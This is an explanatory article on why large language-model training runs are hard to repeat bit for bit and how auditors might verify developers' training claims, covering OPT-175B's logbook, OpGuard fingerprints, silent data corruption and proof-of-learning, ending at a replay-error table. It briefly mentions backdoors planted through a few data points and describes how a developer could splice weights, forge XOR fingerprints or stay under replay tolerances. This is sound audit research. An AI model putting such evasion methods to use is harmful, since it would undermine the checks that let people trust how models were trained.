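# Non-reproducible training runs and the checking of claims about how an AI model was trained

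## Why large training runs are hard to repeat exactly

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. A run is reproducible if repeating it with the same code, data and settings produces the same weights. Without special precautions, large runs are not reproducible, because their arithmetic involves rounding that depends on details of timing and hardware that developers usually don't record, and small differences carry forward from one step to the next. The second model tends to perform about as well as the first, so the differences are harmless for most commercial purposes, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to check a developer's account of how a model was trained.

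Process-based assurance means arguing that a model is safe from evidence about how its developer trained it, as well as from tests of the finished model. This evidence might fill gaps that tests leave. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company Gensyn trained for outsiders to check. It notes that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A tester who does not know that input is unlikely to find it. An auditor who reran the training on the declared data and got the same weights, bit for bit, would at least know that nothing undeclared had gone in. The declared data might still be harmful, but the auditor could inspect them.

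### One training step

Training proceeds in steps, all alike. The program takes a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and runs it through the model. This forward pass yields a prediction for every next token and a loss, a single number for how wrong the predictions were. A backward pass then works out the gradient, which holds, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Last comes the update, which in its simplest form is

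w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) stands for the weights at step t, g(t) for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move. Optimizers in common use, such as AdamW, also keep running averages of past gradients. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the run at one point, therefore usually holds those averages as well as the weights. The cycle repeats many thousands of times.

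Almost everything computed in a training step is a sum. Each entry of a matrix product adds up thousands of terms, and the gradient adds up contributions from every token in the batch. Developers divide this work among up to thousands of GPUs, the parallel processors used to train most models, and each GPU divides its share among its own internal processors. The hardware then has to combine the partial sums in some order. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a discrepancy in the last digit of one weight at step 10 enters the calculations in step 11 and every later step.

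### Rounded addition depends on order

Computers store most of the numbers in a training run in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition, so the result is 100. If it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4), it adds 0.8 to 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. The machine is working correctly in both cases, but floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the grouping of the terms can affect the result.

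The same effect occurs in real formats, which keep more digits. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a single-precision example in which 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ − 10⁸ is zero if the machine adds from left to right, but the correct 10⁻⁶ if it cancels the large numbers first. The order in which a long sum is added up, called the reduction order, determines the last digits of the result.

In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues ran one parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor and got answers that differed from the sixteenth digit on. When they fixed the order of the additions, all ten answers matched. They then trained a small neural network 1,000 times on one GPU type, using identical inputs and only one operation whose order could vary. Each training run made ten passes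 over a dataset of 2,708 scientific papers. All 1,000 networks ended with different weights, though their losses were similar. With a deterministic version of that operation, the variation vanished, but training took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18.

### Where the order changes

Inside a single GPU, the usual cause is atomic addition, an instruction that lets one internal processor add its partial result to a shared memory cell while the hardware keeps the others out. Every result is included, but the results are added in the order they arrive, which depends on timing. Qiang and colleagues trace the problem to the backward pass of attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in its context, where many processors contribute to the same piece of the gradient. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from one of the largest Chinese developers, names the same instruction as a frequent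 cause. Making the processors add in a fixed order solves the problem, but they then have to wait for one another. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, this can cut the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues reordered the work so that fewer processors sat idle, which sped up the deterministic version by as much as 1.28 times. They also report that a fixed order slows most other operations in a language model only slightly.

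A second variation arises before the sum begins. A kernel is a small GPU program for one operation, and several kernels may exist for the same operation, each splitting the sum differently. Software commonly picks among them by speed. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the documentation page of the most common training framework, describes an optional feature that times several algorithms and keeps the fastest; because timings are noisy, it may settle on a different one the next time, even on the same machine. Other choices are stable but opaque. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, studied cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix multiplication, which selects its kernel from the dimensions of the problem by a rule that NVIDIA does not publish. An auditor with the developer's complete source code would still not find the reduction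 order in it. (The same rule breaks batch invariance, the property that an input gives the same bits whatever other inputs share its batch.)

The parallelism layout, the way developers divide a model and its data among chips, can also make a run hard to repeat. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a slice of the batch, tensor parallelism cuts individual matrices into pieces, and context parallelism cuts up long texts. Each can split a sum at different points, so a change from two chips to four may change the order of addition. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *CertiSum* by training a model with 8 billion parameters in a 4-bit number format for 200 steps and moving it to a new layout every 40. With ordinary arithmetic, the loss diverged from that of an uninterrupted one-GPU run at step 41, directly after the first move, and the gap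 later reached 4.2% on web text. A control run that stopped and resumed at the same points on a single GPU matched exactly, so the divergence came from the layout changes and not the interruptions. Four-bit training is an unfavourable case. In a separate test, going from two GPUs to four changed 18 times as many output tokens in the 4-bit format as in BF16, the 16-bit format common in training.

Developers cannot always keep the layout constant, because chips fail during long runs and the number available changes. Even with a constant layout, the chips have to exchange and add their partial gradients over a network, and the communication library sets the order. Rhyner and colleagues explain that in NVIDIA's library, the order depends on message size, the number of GPUs and the wiring between them.

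### Other sources of difference

Training also uses random numbers for tasks such as setting the initial weights and shuffling the data. A program generates them from a starting value, the seed, but recording the seed is not enough to reproduce them on a different type of machine. Donaghy and colleagues note that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed, and that on an NVIDIA GPU, which random numbers go with which data depends on how the work was split. They solve this by computing each random value directly from the seed and the value's position, so that nothing else can affect it.

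Data order also makes runs hard to repeat. In conventional data loaders, the order of batches depends on the number of workers, so a rerun on half as many chips may show the model the same texts in different batches. The second run is then a different computation, and the differences go beyond rounding. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a loader that keeps the batches identical when the number of GPUs changes, as long as the data recipe stays the same.

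Software updates can also change a run's results. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, or even across revisions of its code. According to Yang and colleagues, a driver update can have the same effect, because the driver produces the final machine instructions for some programs only when they load. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, presents a debugging system for large runs at ByteDance and describes training that lasts for weeks on rapidly changing software. To replay such a run, an auditor might need several versions of the software and a record of when each was in use.

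Different kinds of chip round differently even when they add numbers in the same order. A common case is the expression a × b + c. For 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60, the three-digit machine gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01 if it rounds after the multiplication, but 0.0088 if it fuses the two operations and rounds once at the end. Compilers make this choice differently for different hardware. Chips also treat numbers very close to zero differently. Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default. The units that do most of the matrix arithmetic are even harder to match, because manufacturers only partly document their rounding, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains. When Rhyner and colleagues trained the same model from the same starting point on an AMD and an NVIDIA chip, using each vendor's own matrix library, the losses differed from the first step. On web text, the median difference was 0.75%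 and the largest was 13%.

Differences between individual chips of the same model are a smaller problem. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that different physical cards of the same NVIDIA model gave identical outputs without any special settings. The experiment only ran models that were already trained, but it suggests that an auditor can use different machines from the developer's if they are the same type.

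Repeating a run exactly also requires chips that work properly. Some chips have latent defects that occasionally produce a wrong number without an error message, a fault known as silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared defective machines with healthy ones, using deterministic software so that any mismatch had to come from the hardware. The loss curves looked alike, but the weights on the defective machines drifted away from the correct ones. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, observe that such faults can pass for harmless rounding noise but can also derail a run. They propose recomputing the latest step whenever an update looks suspicious. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught only 71% of the faults that its developers injected into one small model and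 63% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. An honest record may therefore contain steps that no healthy machine can reproduce, so a failed replay does not by itself prove deceit.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the factors that together determine a trained model: code, data, settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software down to the compiler, and the hardware down to the way the chips are connected. All of them are needed to determine the result. If engineers intervene during a run, for example by restarting it from an earlier checkpoint, their interventions also affect the model.

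### Three meanings of repeating a run

People who say that a run is or is not repeatable may have any of three things in mind.

Run-to-run determinism means that the same computation on the same machines and software gives the same bits every time. It requires a fixed order for every sum, but it does not require two kinds of chip to give the same results. The overhead can be low. In a comparison of existing systems, Rhyner and colleagues list 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models.

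Bitwise reproducibility is the stronger property that the same computation gives the same bits on different hardware or on a different number of chips. Donaghy and colleagues stress that a run can repeat perfectly on its own GPU and still give different results from an identical run elsewhere. Achieving the stronger property has so far slowed training more. In the same comparison, Open-1B's running time is 5.2 to 6.8 times that of ordinary BF16 training. CertiSum, a newer method for 4-bit training, makes a step on larger inputs take 12% to 60% longer than in the same 4-bit training without exact sums.

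The third and loosest meaning is that someone who follows the same recipe gets a similar model. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) did this with an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*. They retrained it at Google on a different type of chip and with different software, and matched the original on held-out measurements. The match is good evidence that the published recipe works but poor evidence that the published weights came from it, since a version with a planted backdoor could have matched the same measurements. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which Hatta discusses, uses this looser sense, requiring only enough information to build a substantially equivalent system.

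The terms have no settled meaning, so a promise of "reproducible training" needs a closer look. *Determinism and reproducibility*, AMD's guide to its training software, uses "reproducible" for training with fixed seeds on unchanged hardware and software, and "bitwise-deterministic" for a more demanding standard. Donaghy and colleagues treat "reproducible" as the more demanding of the two terms.

### What an auditor may want to check

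The right kind of repetition depends on the claim. A developer might make any of these claims about a run:

- that certain data went into it, for instance a licensed collection of books;
- that certain data did not, for instance the answers to a benchmark or papers on dangerous pathogens;
- that it used no more than a stated amount of computation;
- that it followed particular code and settings, including particular training methods;
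- that nobody intervened, or that the interventions were the ones on record;
- that the weights now in use came out of this run and no other.

The other claims depend on the last one, because even a flawless history of one model is not evidence about another. It is harder to show that a document was absent from training than that it was used, because one genuine entry in the record is enough to show use, while showing absence takes a record with no gaps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) therefore treats inclusion and exclusion as separate questions that a verification method has to answer.

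Even a fully verified claim about how a model was trained may reveal little about its safety. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips that keep trustworthy records of their own work, gives the example of checking whether a model underwent reinforcement learning. The paper concedes that the answer may not be very useful today, but suggests that future research into how safety depends on training methods could make it more useful. This limitation applies to process-based assurance generally, and more reproducible arithmetic will not remove it.

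### Records, replays and samples

All of an auditor's checks start from a process record, which is whatever the developer kept from the run: logs, checkpoints, data order, code versions, and notes of manual changes. A record complete enough to replay the run is called a training transcript.

Verification schemes use hashes to stop a developer from rewriting the record later. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer who publishes a record's hash therefore commits to its contents while keeping them private, because any later change to the record would give a different hash. If outsiders could guess the contents, the developer mixes in random bits before hashing. Hashes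 can also form a chain, in which each step's entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so the final hash fixes the entire history.

A commitment fixes what a training record contains, but a developer can commit to a fabricated record. Comparing hashes also cannot allow for rounding differences. If a replayed checkpoint differs from the recorded one in the last bit of one weight, their hashes look as unrelated as those of two different models. An auditor can therefore compare hashes only where the replay is exact. Otherwise, the auditor needs the checkpoint values themselves and a tolerance, which is the largest difference to accept as rounding noise.

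An auditor who has a committed record can choose among three kinds of evidence. The most thorough is full replay, which recomputes the entire run. It requires at least as much computation as the original, plus any slowdown from exact arithmetic, and Liu and Sharma consider it impractical for routine checks of research claims.

The easiest way to check a claim about training is to rely on the records alone. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes how a developer can sign statements about data, code, software environment, settings and hardware, and tie them to the hash of the finished model. The signature shows who made the statement and which file it concerns. An auditor can test such records for gaps and contradictions but still has to trust the developer's account of what happened. A published archive may contain enough to check the records but not enough to repeat the work behind them.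 *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking fine-tuning that a client has outsourced, comes with 1,689 source files but gives only locations and hashes for 172 large checkpoint and state files. A reader can inspect the recorded verdicts and recompute the summaries, but would need the missing files, the matching versions of model and data, and a compatible GPU to repeat all the audits.

In between lies the replay of samples. The auditor picks some steps, loads the checkpoint before each, recomputes the step and compares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, and argues that it could verify practically every property of a run, since the developer has to hand over the whole transcript. How many steps are enough follows from a short calculation. Suppose a fraction f of the steps in the record is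 false. A random pick misses the false ones with probability 1 − f, and k independent picks all miss with probability (1 − f)^k, so

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, the chance is about 95%, regardless of the total length of the run. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues used the same reasoning in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to check files on an untrusted server. If the server has corrupted 1% of 10,000 blocks, 460 random checks will reveal it with a probability above 99%. For a training run of 100,000 steps, 300 checks repeat 0.3% of the original computation, or more if checkpoints are sparse and the replay has to start before the chosen step.

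The formula assumes conditions that a real audit may not meet. The auditor must draw the steps after the developer has committed to the record, because a developer who knew them in advance could report only those steps honestly. Replaying a false step must also be certain to expose it. If the auditor has to allow for rounding and catches a false step only half the time, 300 checks give a 78% chance of catching at least one, instead of 95%.

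The most serious difficulty arises when f, the fraction of steps that are false, is small. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it, and the auditor would have to replay 95,000 steps for a 95% chance. A single false step can matter a great deal, because a developer could train another model in secret and splice its weights into the record at one point. Every step before and after the splice would replay perfectly. The splice would probably show as an unusually large jump in the weights, which is a reason to check some steps because they look odd and choose only the rest at random.

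## What developers' own logs show about a run

An auditor who wants to replay the steps that look odd can start looking for them in the log that the developer kept during training. Few developers publish these logs. The best-known exception is the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that Meta trained at the end of 2021. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (Meta AI, 2022) explains that the company was releasing all its notes to help other researchers build on the work, and to disclose how much computation the model had taken and how much human effort a run needs when the machines or the training itself become unstable. Meta was writing for other engineers, but the logbook is still a good test of how much an outsider can learn from a candid record.

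### The OPT-175B logbook

Meta trained its OPT model on 992 GPUs. The model's technical report, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures in two months, during which the team replaced more than 100 machines. For each manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The report also estimates that there were more than 70 automatic restarts, based on the difference between the number of machines replaced and the number of manual restarts. The team apparently had no exact count of how many times the run stopped.

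The OPT-175B logbook runs to 114 pages, and many entries are terse. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that uses the model as its main example, quotes "Node failure at ~1950 steps" and "We need to swap out 68." Another entry is a warning that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. The course notes also explain why the team kept a written log even though its software already plotted every curve. A curve shows that the learning rate dropped at some step, but only the engineers' notes give the reason.

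The changes that engineers made by hand matter more to an auditor than the crashes. Meta had planned for the learning rate to rise over the first 2,000 steps and then fall steadily to a tenth of its peak. But the loss sometimes shot up and did not recover, and the team then resumed from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. They chose the checkpoint partly by looking at the loss scale, a number the program multiplies the loss by so that small gradients do not round to zero in a 16-bit format. The program reduces the loss scale when numbers overflow, and it tended to collapse when the loss diverged. The team therefore restarted from points where the loss scale was still at least 1, and after which the outputs of the model's last layer shrank instead of growing without limit.

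Zhang and colleagues list several other changes during the run. The team switched to a simpler optimizer, saw progress stall and switched back. They reset the loss scale, and they moved to a newer version of the Megatron library. Early on, they also changed the gradient clipping threshold, which limits how large an update can get. If the length of the gradient, ‖g‖, exceeds a threshold c, the program replaces the gradient with

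g · c / ‖g‖

so that its length becomes exactly c. The team lowered c from 1.0 to 0.3. Suppose an auditor replays a step whose gradient has length 0.8 and uses the original threshold. The program leaves the gradient alone, although the real run cut it to 0.3, and the auditor's gradient is more than two and a half times too long. To replay a run with changes like these, an auditor needs to know the exact step at which each one took effect. The technical report plots the learning rate that the team actually used, but gives no count of the changes and refers readers to the logbook for the details of clipping.

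A run with so many returns to earlier checkpoints has the shape of a tree. The final weights lie at the end of one path, and the team abandoned the other branches. According to the course notes, a bug in the tensor-parallel code had already spoiled some of the first tuning runs, and the team had given up one full-scale run, number 11, in favour of number 12. An auditor checking a limit on computation has to count every branch. The abandoned branches matter less to a claim about which data shaped the final weights, because data read only on those branches influenced them just through the decisions that engineers made after seeing the results.

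The public figures for OPT-175B allow a rough check of this kind. A web page about the model, *OPT-175B*, gives the total computation as 4.3 × 10²³ operations. At the best speed Meta reported, 147 trillion operations per second on each GPU, 992 GPUs would take about 34 days. The run lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, although Susan Zhang, the technical report's first author, has spoken of 56. According to the web page, the job was actually running for between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time. Crashes, diagnostics and discarded steps probably explain most of the remainder, and nothing suggests that Meta was hiding anything. But three or four weeks on 992 GPUs is enough to train another, smaller model, so an auditor enforcing a limit would want an itemised account of that time.

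A log is most useful to an auditor for choosing which steps to replay. Somebody could most easily have changed the weights, the data or the settings at a restart. OPT-175B's schedule covered 300 billion tokens in batches of 2 million, or about 150,000 steps. If hardware trouble caused roughly 105 restarts, then 300 steps drawn at random have only a 19% chance of including any step that directly followed a restart. An auditor with a list of restarts and the matching checkpoints could replay all 105 of those steps with about a third of the work that the random sample would take. But the developer supplies the list, and a developer who had tampered with the run at one restart would have a reason to leave it out.

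### Later runs

Hardware failures became more frequent as the number of chips grew, but engineers now handle few of them by hand. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and software handled nearly all the recoveries. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a similar system that kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive 97% of the time. Engineers don't write notes about automatic restarts, so the record of such a run has to come from the recovery software.

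Repairing a training run can change the data that the model learns from. When the loss spiked during the training of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, engineers returned to a checkpoint from before the spike and skipped some of the batches that came next. As a result, the model didn't see its data in the order the data loader had planned, and some of the planned texts never influenced the weights. According to Zhou and colleagues, PaLM's software could resume from any checkpoint with bitwise identical results, which required tight control over the entire hardware and software stack. In principle, an auditor with the same stack could have replayed the run exactly, even across a skip, given the data, the code and the list of skipped batches.

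Some open projects now publish much more than Meta did in 2022. For OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI released training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and the final weights. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, develops its models in public and publishes the code and metrics of its experiments. An outsider can compare the written account of such a run with its code and can restart training from a published checkpoint, though the results will match exactly only if the developer also controlled the arithmetic.

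### A falling loss can hide a wrong computation

Developers publish the loss curve more often than any other part of a log, but it is weak evidence that a run did what its developer intended. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a system that Amazon uses to check training software. In September and October 2026 they applied it to five recent open models in three training frameworks and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error message and the loss kept falling.

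A falling loss shows only that the model is getting better at predicting the tokens it receives, which may be the wrong ones. In fine-tuning on conversations, for example, a setting called the loss mask selects the parts of the text from which the model learns. If the mask is wrong, the model may learn to predict the user's questions in addition to the assistant's answers, and its loss on those tokens will fall too. Other errors arise when software saves the weights, loads them again or converts them to another format. Wen and colleagues test the conversion by training for one step with a learning rate of zero and then exporting the model. The step leaves the weights unchanged, so the exported weights must match the originals bit for bit, and any difference is a fault in the software. An auditor who has verified a run up to its last checkpoint should do a similar test, because a faulty export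 can leave customers using a different model from the one whose history the auditor checked.

In their paper on OpGuard, Zhou and colleagues describe an elusive silent error that engineers at ByteDance encountered while training a model for images and text on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, an alarm flagged the length of the gradient. Experienced developers spent five days rerunning the job with different options and kernels but made no progress.

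The fault was in the kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Certain rare patterns of tokens triggered a race condition, in which different parts of the kernel used the same memory without waiting for one another. Unlike the atomic additions that make ordinary runs hard to repeat, this race put wrong values into a few rows of the table.

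The loss was identical to that of a correct run up to step 3,080. At step 3,081 it differed by about 0.00001, on a loss of between 4 and 5, which is too small to notice on a curve. Visible symptoms appeared later, at a different step and in different layers each time the engineers reran the job. The engineers searched the forward pass where the symptoms appeared, but the race condition had occurred in the backward pass before it. When the same bug returned in a later run, around step 1,535, the engineers used OpGuard to find it in about 15 minutes. The bug was in a PyTorch kernel and had been there for seven years.

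### How OpGuard finds the first difference

OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run that should perform the same computation. The reference might use an older version of the software, switch off one option, or repeat the same job. Both runs start from the same checkpoint. A short trial identifies the main operations they share, such as matrix products, normalisations and attention blocks, and OpGuard then records a fingerprint of each operation's inputs and outputs. It compares the runs at these points because correct versions of the software may divide up the work inside an operation differently but must pass the same numbers on to the next one.

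The fingerprint is a simple one. OpGuard cuts the raw bytes of an array into 32-bit words x₁ to xₙ and combines them with the operation XOR:

F = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ

Each bit of F is 1 if an odd number of the words have a 1 in that position, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any single bit in the array therefore changes F. If two arrays differ in a random way, their fingerprints match with probability 2⁻³², or about one in four billion.

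OpGuard next lines up the two lists of fingerprints, allowing for operations that one run merged or carried out in a slightly different order. It then looks for the first mismatch, which is where the engineers begin their search. Later mismatches are of little help because each operation uses the results of earlier ones, so one wrong number soon affects many later results.

This only works if rounding does not cause mismatches of its own. To make runs deterministic, OpGuard fixes the random seeds, the data order, the choice of kernels and the order in which GPUs add up their gradients before a comparison. It deliberately does not control the timing of custom kernels, because Zhou and colleagues hold that a correct kernel should give the same bits whatever its timing, and they treat any variation as a bug. With these controls, they compared runs whose code differed by more than 10,000 lines.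 For runs with different tensor-parallel layouts, OpGuard has a mode in which every GPU carries out the full computation. This makes the reduction order the same in both runs, but the GPUs no longer save work by sharing it.

Fingerprinting every operation made training take 1.8 to 1.95 times as long in tests on up to 512 processors. A lighter mode, which skips some operations that rarely go wrong, added 25% to 45% to training time. Saving the arrays themselves instead of fingerprints would have slowed training about 3,000-fold.

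ByteDance's teams brought 20 production failures to OpGuard after other methods had failed, and it located the source of all 20. In the 11 cases with reliable records, engineers had needed between four hours and 14 days to find the cause by hand. They estimated that OpGuard took them between 5 and 30 minutes. Several of the bugs would have made an honest log misleading:

- In one run, the software resumed from a checkpoint but overwrote the optimizer's step counter with zero. A log entry saying that training had resumed from that checkpoint would have been true, but the run did not continue from the state that the developer had saved.
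- In another, a routine that measured the model's performance overwrote numbers that training was still using, so measuring the model changed it.
- A third pair of runs differed because the GPUs' wiring led the communication library to add gradients in another order. Neither run was wrong.

A mismatch can be harmless even after careful preparation. When ByteDance's engineers first apply OpGuard to a new model, they typically find between two and ten harmless differences, for example in padding that no later operation reads. They then add rules so that OpGuard ignores these differences. An auditor would have to review the rules, because a developer could also use one to exclude a difference that matters.

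Zhou and colleagues also tested OpGuard with a looser comparison, removing the determinism controls and treating values that differed only slightly as equal. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, OpGuard pinpointed 10 of the 20 bugs, and with 10⁻³ only 7. The error in the embedding case would have been easy to miss among differences of that size. These bugs were accidental, but somebody who knew the tolerance in advance could deliberately try to stay below it.

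### Faulty chips in production

OpGuard's developers built it to find software mistakes, but it also found defective hardware. Its permanent monitoring mode, which checks only the data GPUs exchange with one another and slows training by no more than about 1%, has detected more than 21 cases of silent data corruption. Zhou and colleagues describe 21 separate machines, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks before the job began. In one case, which took engineers 14 days to solve by hand, a chip flipped a single bit and sent a token to the wrong part of the model. The job crashed about 30 operations later with an error message that seemed unrelated.

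*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* presents AEGIS, a monitoring system that found 18 incidents of corruption and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of production training, while slowing training by 0.86%. That is one incident for every 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Google has reported that corruption disrupted the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta counted six incidents in 54 days of training Llama 3, a somewhat lower rate per GPU. None of these figures include undetected corruption.

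An auditor can use these rates to put a rough limit on how many failed replays a developer can blame on faulty chips. A single claim of this kind can be hard to disprove. Zhou and colleagues describe a failure on 1,024 machines that disappeared when they repeated the run on 512, because the faulty machine was not among them. At the rate that AEGIS measured, a two-month run on 10,000 GPUs should have seven or eight detected incidents. One defective GPU can spoil many steps before anyone removes it, so the number of bad steps may be much higher, but they should cluster around particular machines and dates. A developer who monitored the run would have a record of when each faulty machine was removed. If the failed replays are scattered over the run and match none of those dates, bad hardware is a poor explanation.

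### Fingerprints as evidence for an outsider

ByteDance uses fingerprints to find its own mistakes, so nobody there has a motive to fake them, but an outside auditor could not assume the same of a developer. XOR fingerprints are easy to forge, because somebody who has altered an array can restore the old fingerprint by adjusting a single 32-bit word. XOR also ignores order, so swapping two rows of a table leaves F unchanged. Zhou and colleagues accept these weaknesses because a stronger hash would force them to check fewer operations or disturb the run more. For an audit, a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 would be safer, though the developer would have to accept the extra overhead.

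Agreement between two runs also does not show that either is correct, because if both contain the same bug, their fingerprints will match throughout. Wen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each part of a run with a reference that the code under test did not produce. For a single training step, they run the model's original published code on ordinary processors, where it shares no GPU kernels with the training framework. This comparison is more independent than OpGuard's but less exact, because they have to allow for rounding.

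Fingerprints become much more valuable if the auditor can replay some of the steps. The auditor would load a checkpoint, run the declared batch and compare the results operation by operation. The position of the first mismatch would help to explain it. If the results differ at the model's first operation, the real run probably used other data or prepared it differently. In one of OpGuard's test cases, a change in how the inputs were prepared showed up this way. If the results agree until the optimizer updates the weights, the auditor should check the settings for an undeclared change, such as a different learning rate. Comparing only the checkpoints before and after would show that something was wrong, but wouldn't help to identify the cause.

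Without a replay, an outsider has only the developer's word that the fingerprints belong to the declared run. A developer could train on undeclared data, record accurate fingerprints of that computation and publish them with a false list of the data. Nobody could detect the mismatch just by reading them. Committing to the records during the run would stop the developer from changing the false list later, but it wouldn't reveal that the list was false.

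No log, however detailed, can show that there was no other run. The public knows about OPT-175B's abandoned run 11 because Meta chose to publish the notes on it. If Meta had left them out, the record of run 12 would have looked just as complete. An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden run needs something beyond the log, such as an independent account of what the chips were doing, or a law that requires developers to document every attempt and penalises them if they don't.

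## Proof-of-learning and the problem of tolerances

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned the replay of samples into a full protocol for tying a log to a run. It was meant for owners who need to prove that a stolen model is theirs, and for companies that give training work to machines they do not trust. Neither use is a safety audit, but the protocol involves the problem of choosing a tolerance, which every auditor who relies on inexact replay also faces.

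### From checkpoints to a verdict

The developer trains as usual and logs the weights after every k steps, the training examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer then encrypts the log so that only the auditor can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. This stops anyone else from copying the log and claiming to have been first.

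The auditor first checks the initial weights. Training normally starts from random numbers with a known distribution, and a statistical test can check whether the first checkpoint looks like a draw from it. Without this test, a thief could fine-tune a stolen model for a few steps, log only those steps and claim that the stolen weights were the random starting point. When Jia and colleagues tried the test on two image classifiers, it rejected the weights of one after seven training steps on average, and those of the other after a single step. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own log.

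Next, the auditor measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. In every epoch, which is one full pass through the data, the auditor picks the Q intervals with the largest movement, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the k steps. If W(t+k) stands for the recorded weights and W′(t+k) for the replayed ones, the interval passes when

d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ

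where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance.

Checking the largest movements defends against splices. Jia and colleagues built a spliced log by joining the start of one run to a fine-tuned copy of a different model. The jump at the join was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models and far larger than any update in honest training, so checking only the largest movement in each epoch was enough to find it. An auditor who checked one random step per epoch would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

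The auditor replays a fraction Q·k/S of the original computation, where S is the number of steps in an epoch. With 390 steps per epoch, a checkpoint every k = 39 steps and Q = 1, the auditor repeats a tenth of the run. The developer then has to keep ten checkpoints per epoch, or 2,000 for a run of 200 epochs. Keeping only one per epoch would save storage, but the auditor would have to replay the whole run, because each interval would be a full epoch.

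The auditor also needs to see the data in the replayed batches. By Jia and colleagues' formula, checking one step in each of 200 epochs would reveal about 40% of the dataset. The share would be much smaller for a language model that sees most of its texts only once.

### Why a false log was supposed to be expensive

Jia and colleagues consider a thief who has the final weights and the training data but not the log. They argue that inventing a log would take this thief at least as much work as training the model.

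To work backwards from the final weights, the thief has to recover the earlier weights, w(t−1), from the later ones, w(t), at each training step. But the gradient in the update formula depends on the unknown w(t−1), and nobody has a way to solve the formula for w(t−1) in a neural network. The thief therefore has to guess w(t−1), compute the gradient there and correct the guess. Each guess takes about as much computation as a training step, so going backwards cannot take less computation than going forwards. The invented path must also lead back to weights that pass a test for looking random. When Jia and colleagues worked backwards through 50 steps, they arrived at weights that failed this test.

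The thief could instead start from random weights and steer them towards the stolen ones. But the update rule would have to include the final weights, which an honest developer could not have known during training.

Jia and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that working backwards always takes this much computation. Even if they are right, this offers little protection in a safety audit, where the suspect is the developer. A developer who wants to hide one part of a real run has already done the training and has all the genuine checkpoints, so a false log can be worthwhile even if producing it takes considerable computation.

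### How large the replay error is

To measure the error of an honest replay, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on 50,000 pictures in ten classes, and the larger ResNet-50 on 50,000 pictures in 100 classes. Each run had 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. They then repeated the training with the same initial weights, data order and settings. For comparison, they measured the distance between models trained independently, with different initial weights and data order. An error of 1 on their scale means the replay ended as far from the original as an independently trained model would.

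| Largest replay error | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying single steps from recorded checkpoints | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Replaying the whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
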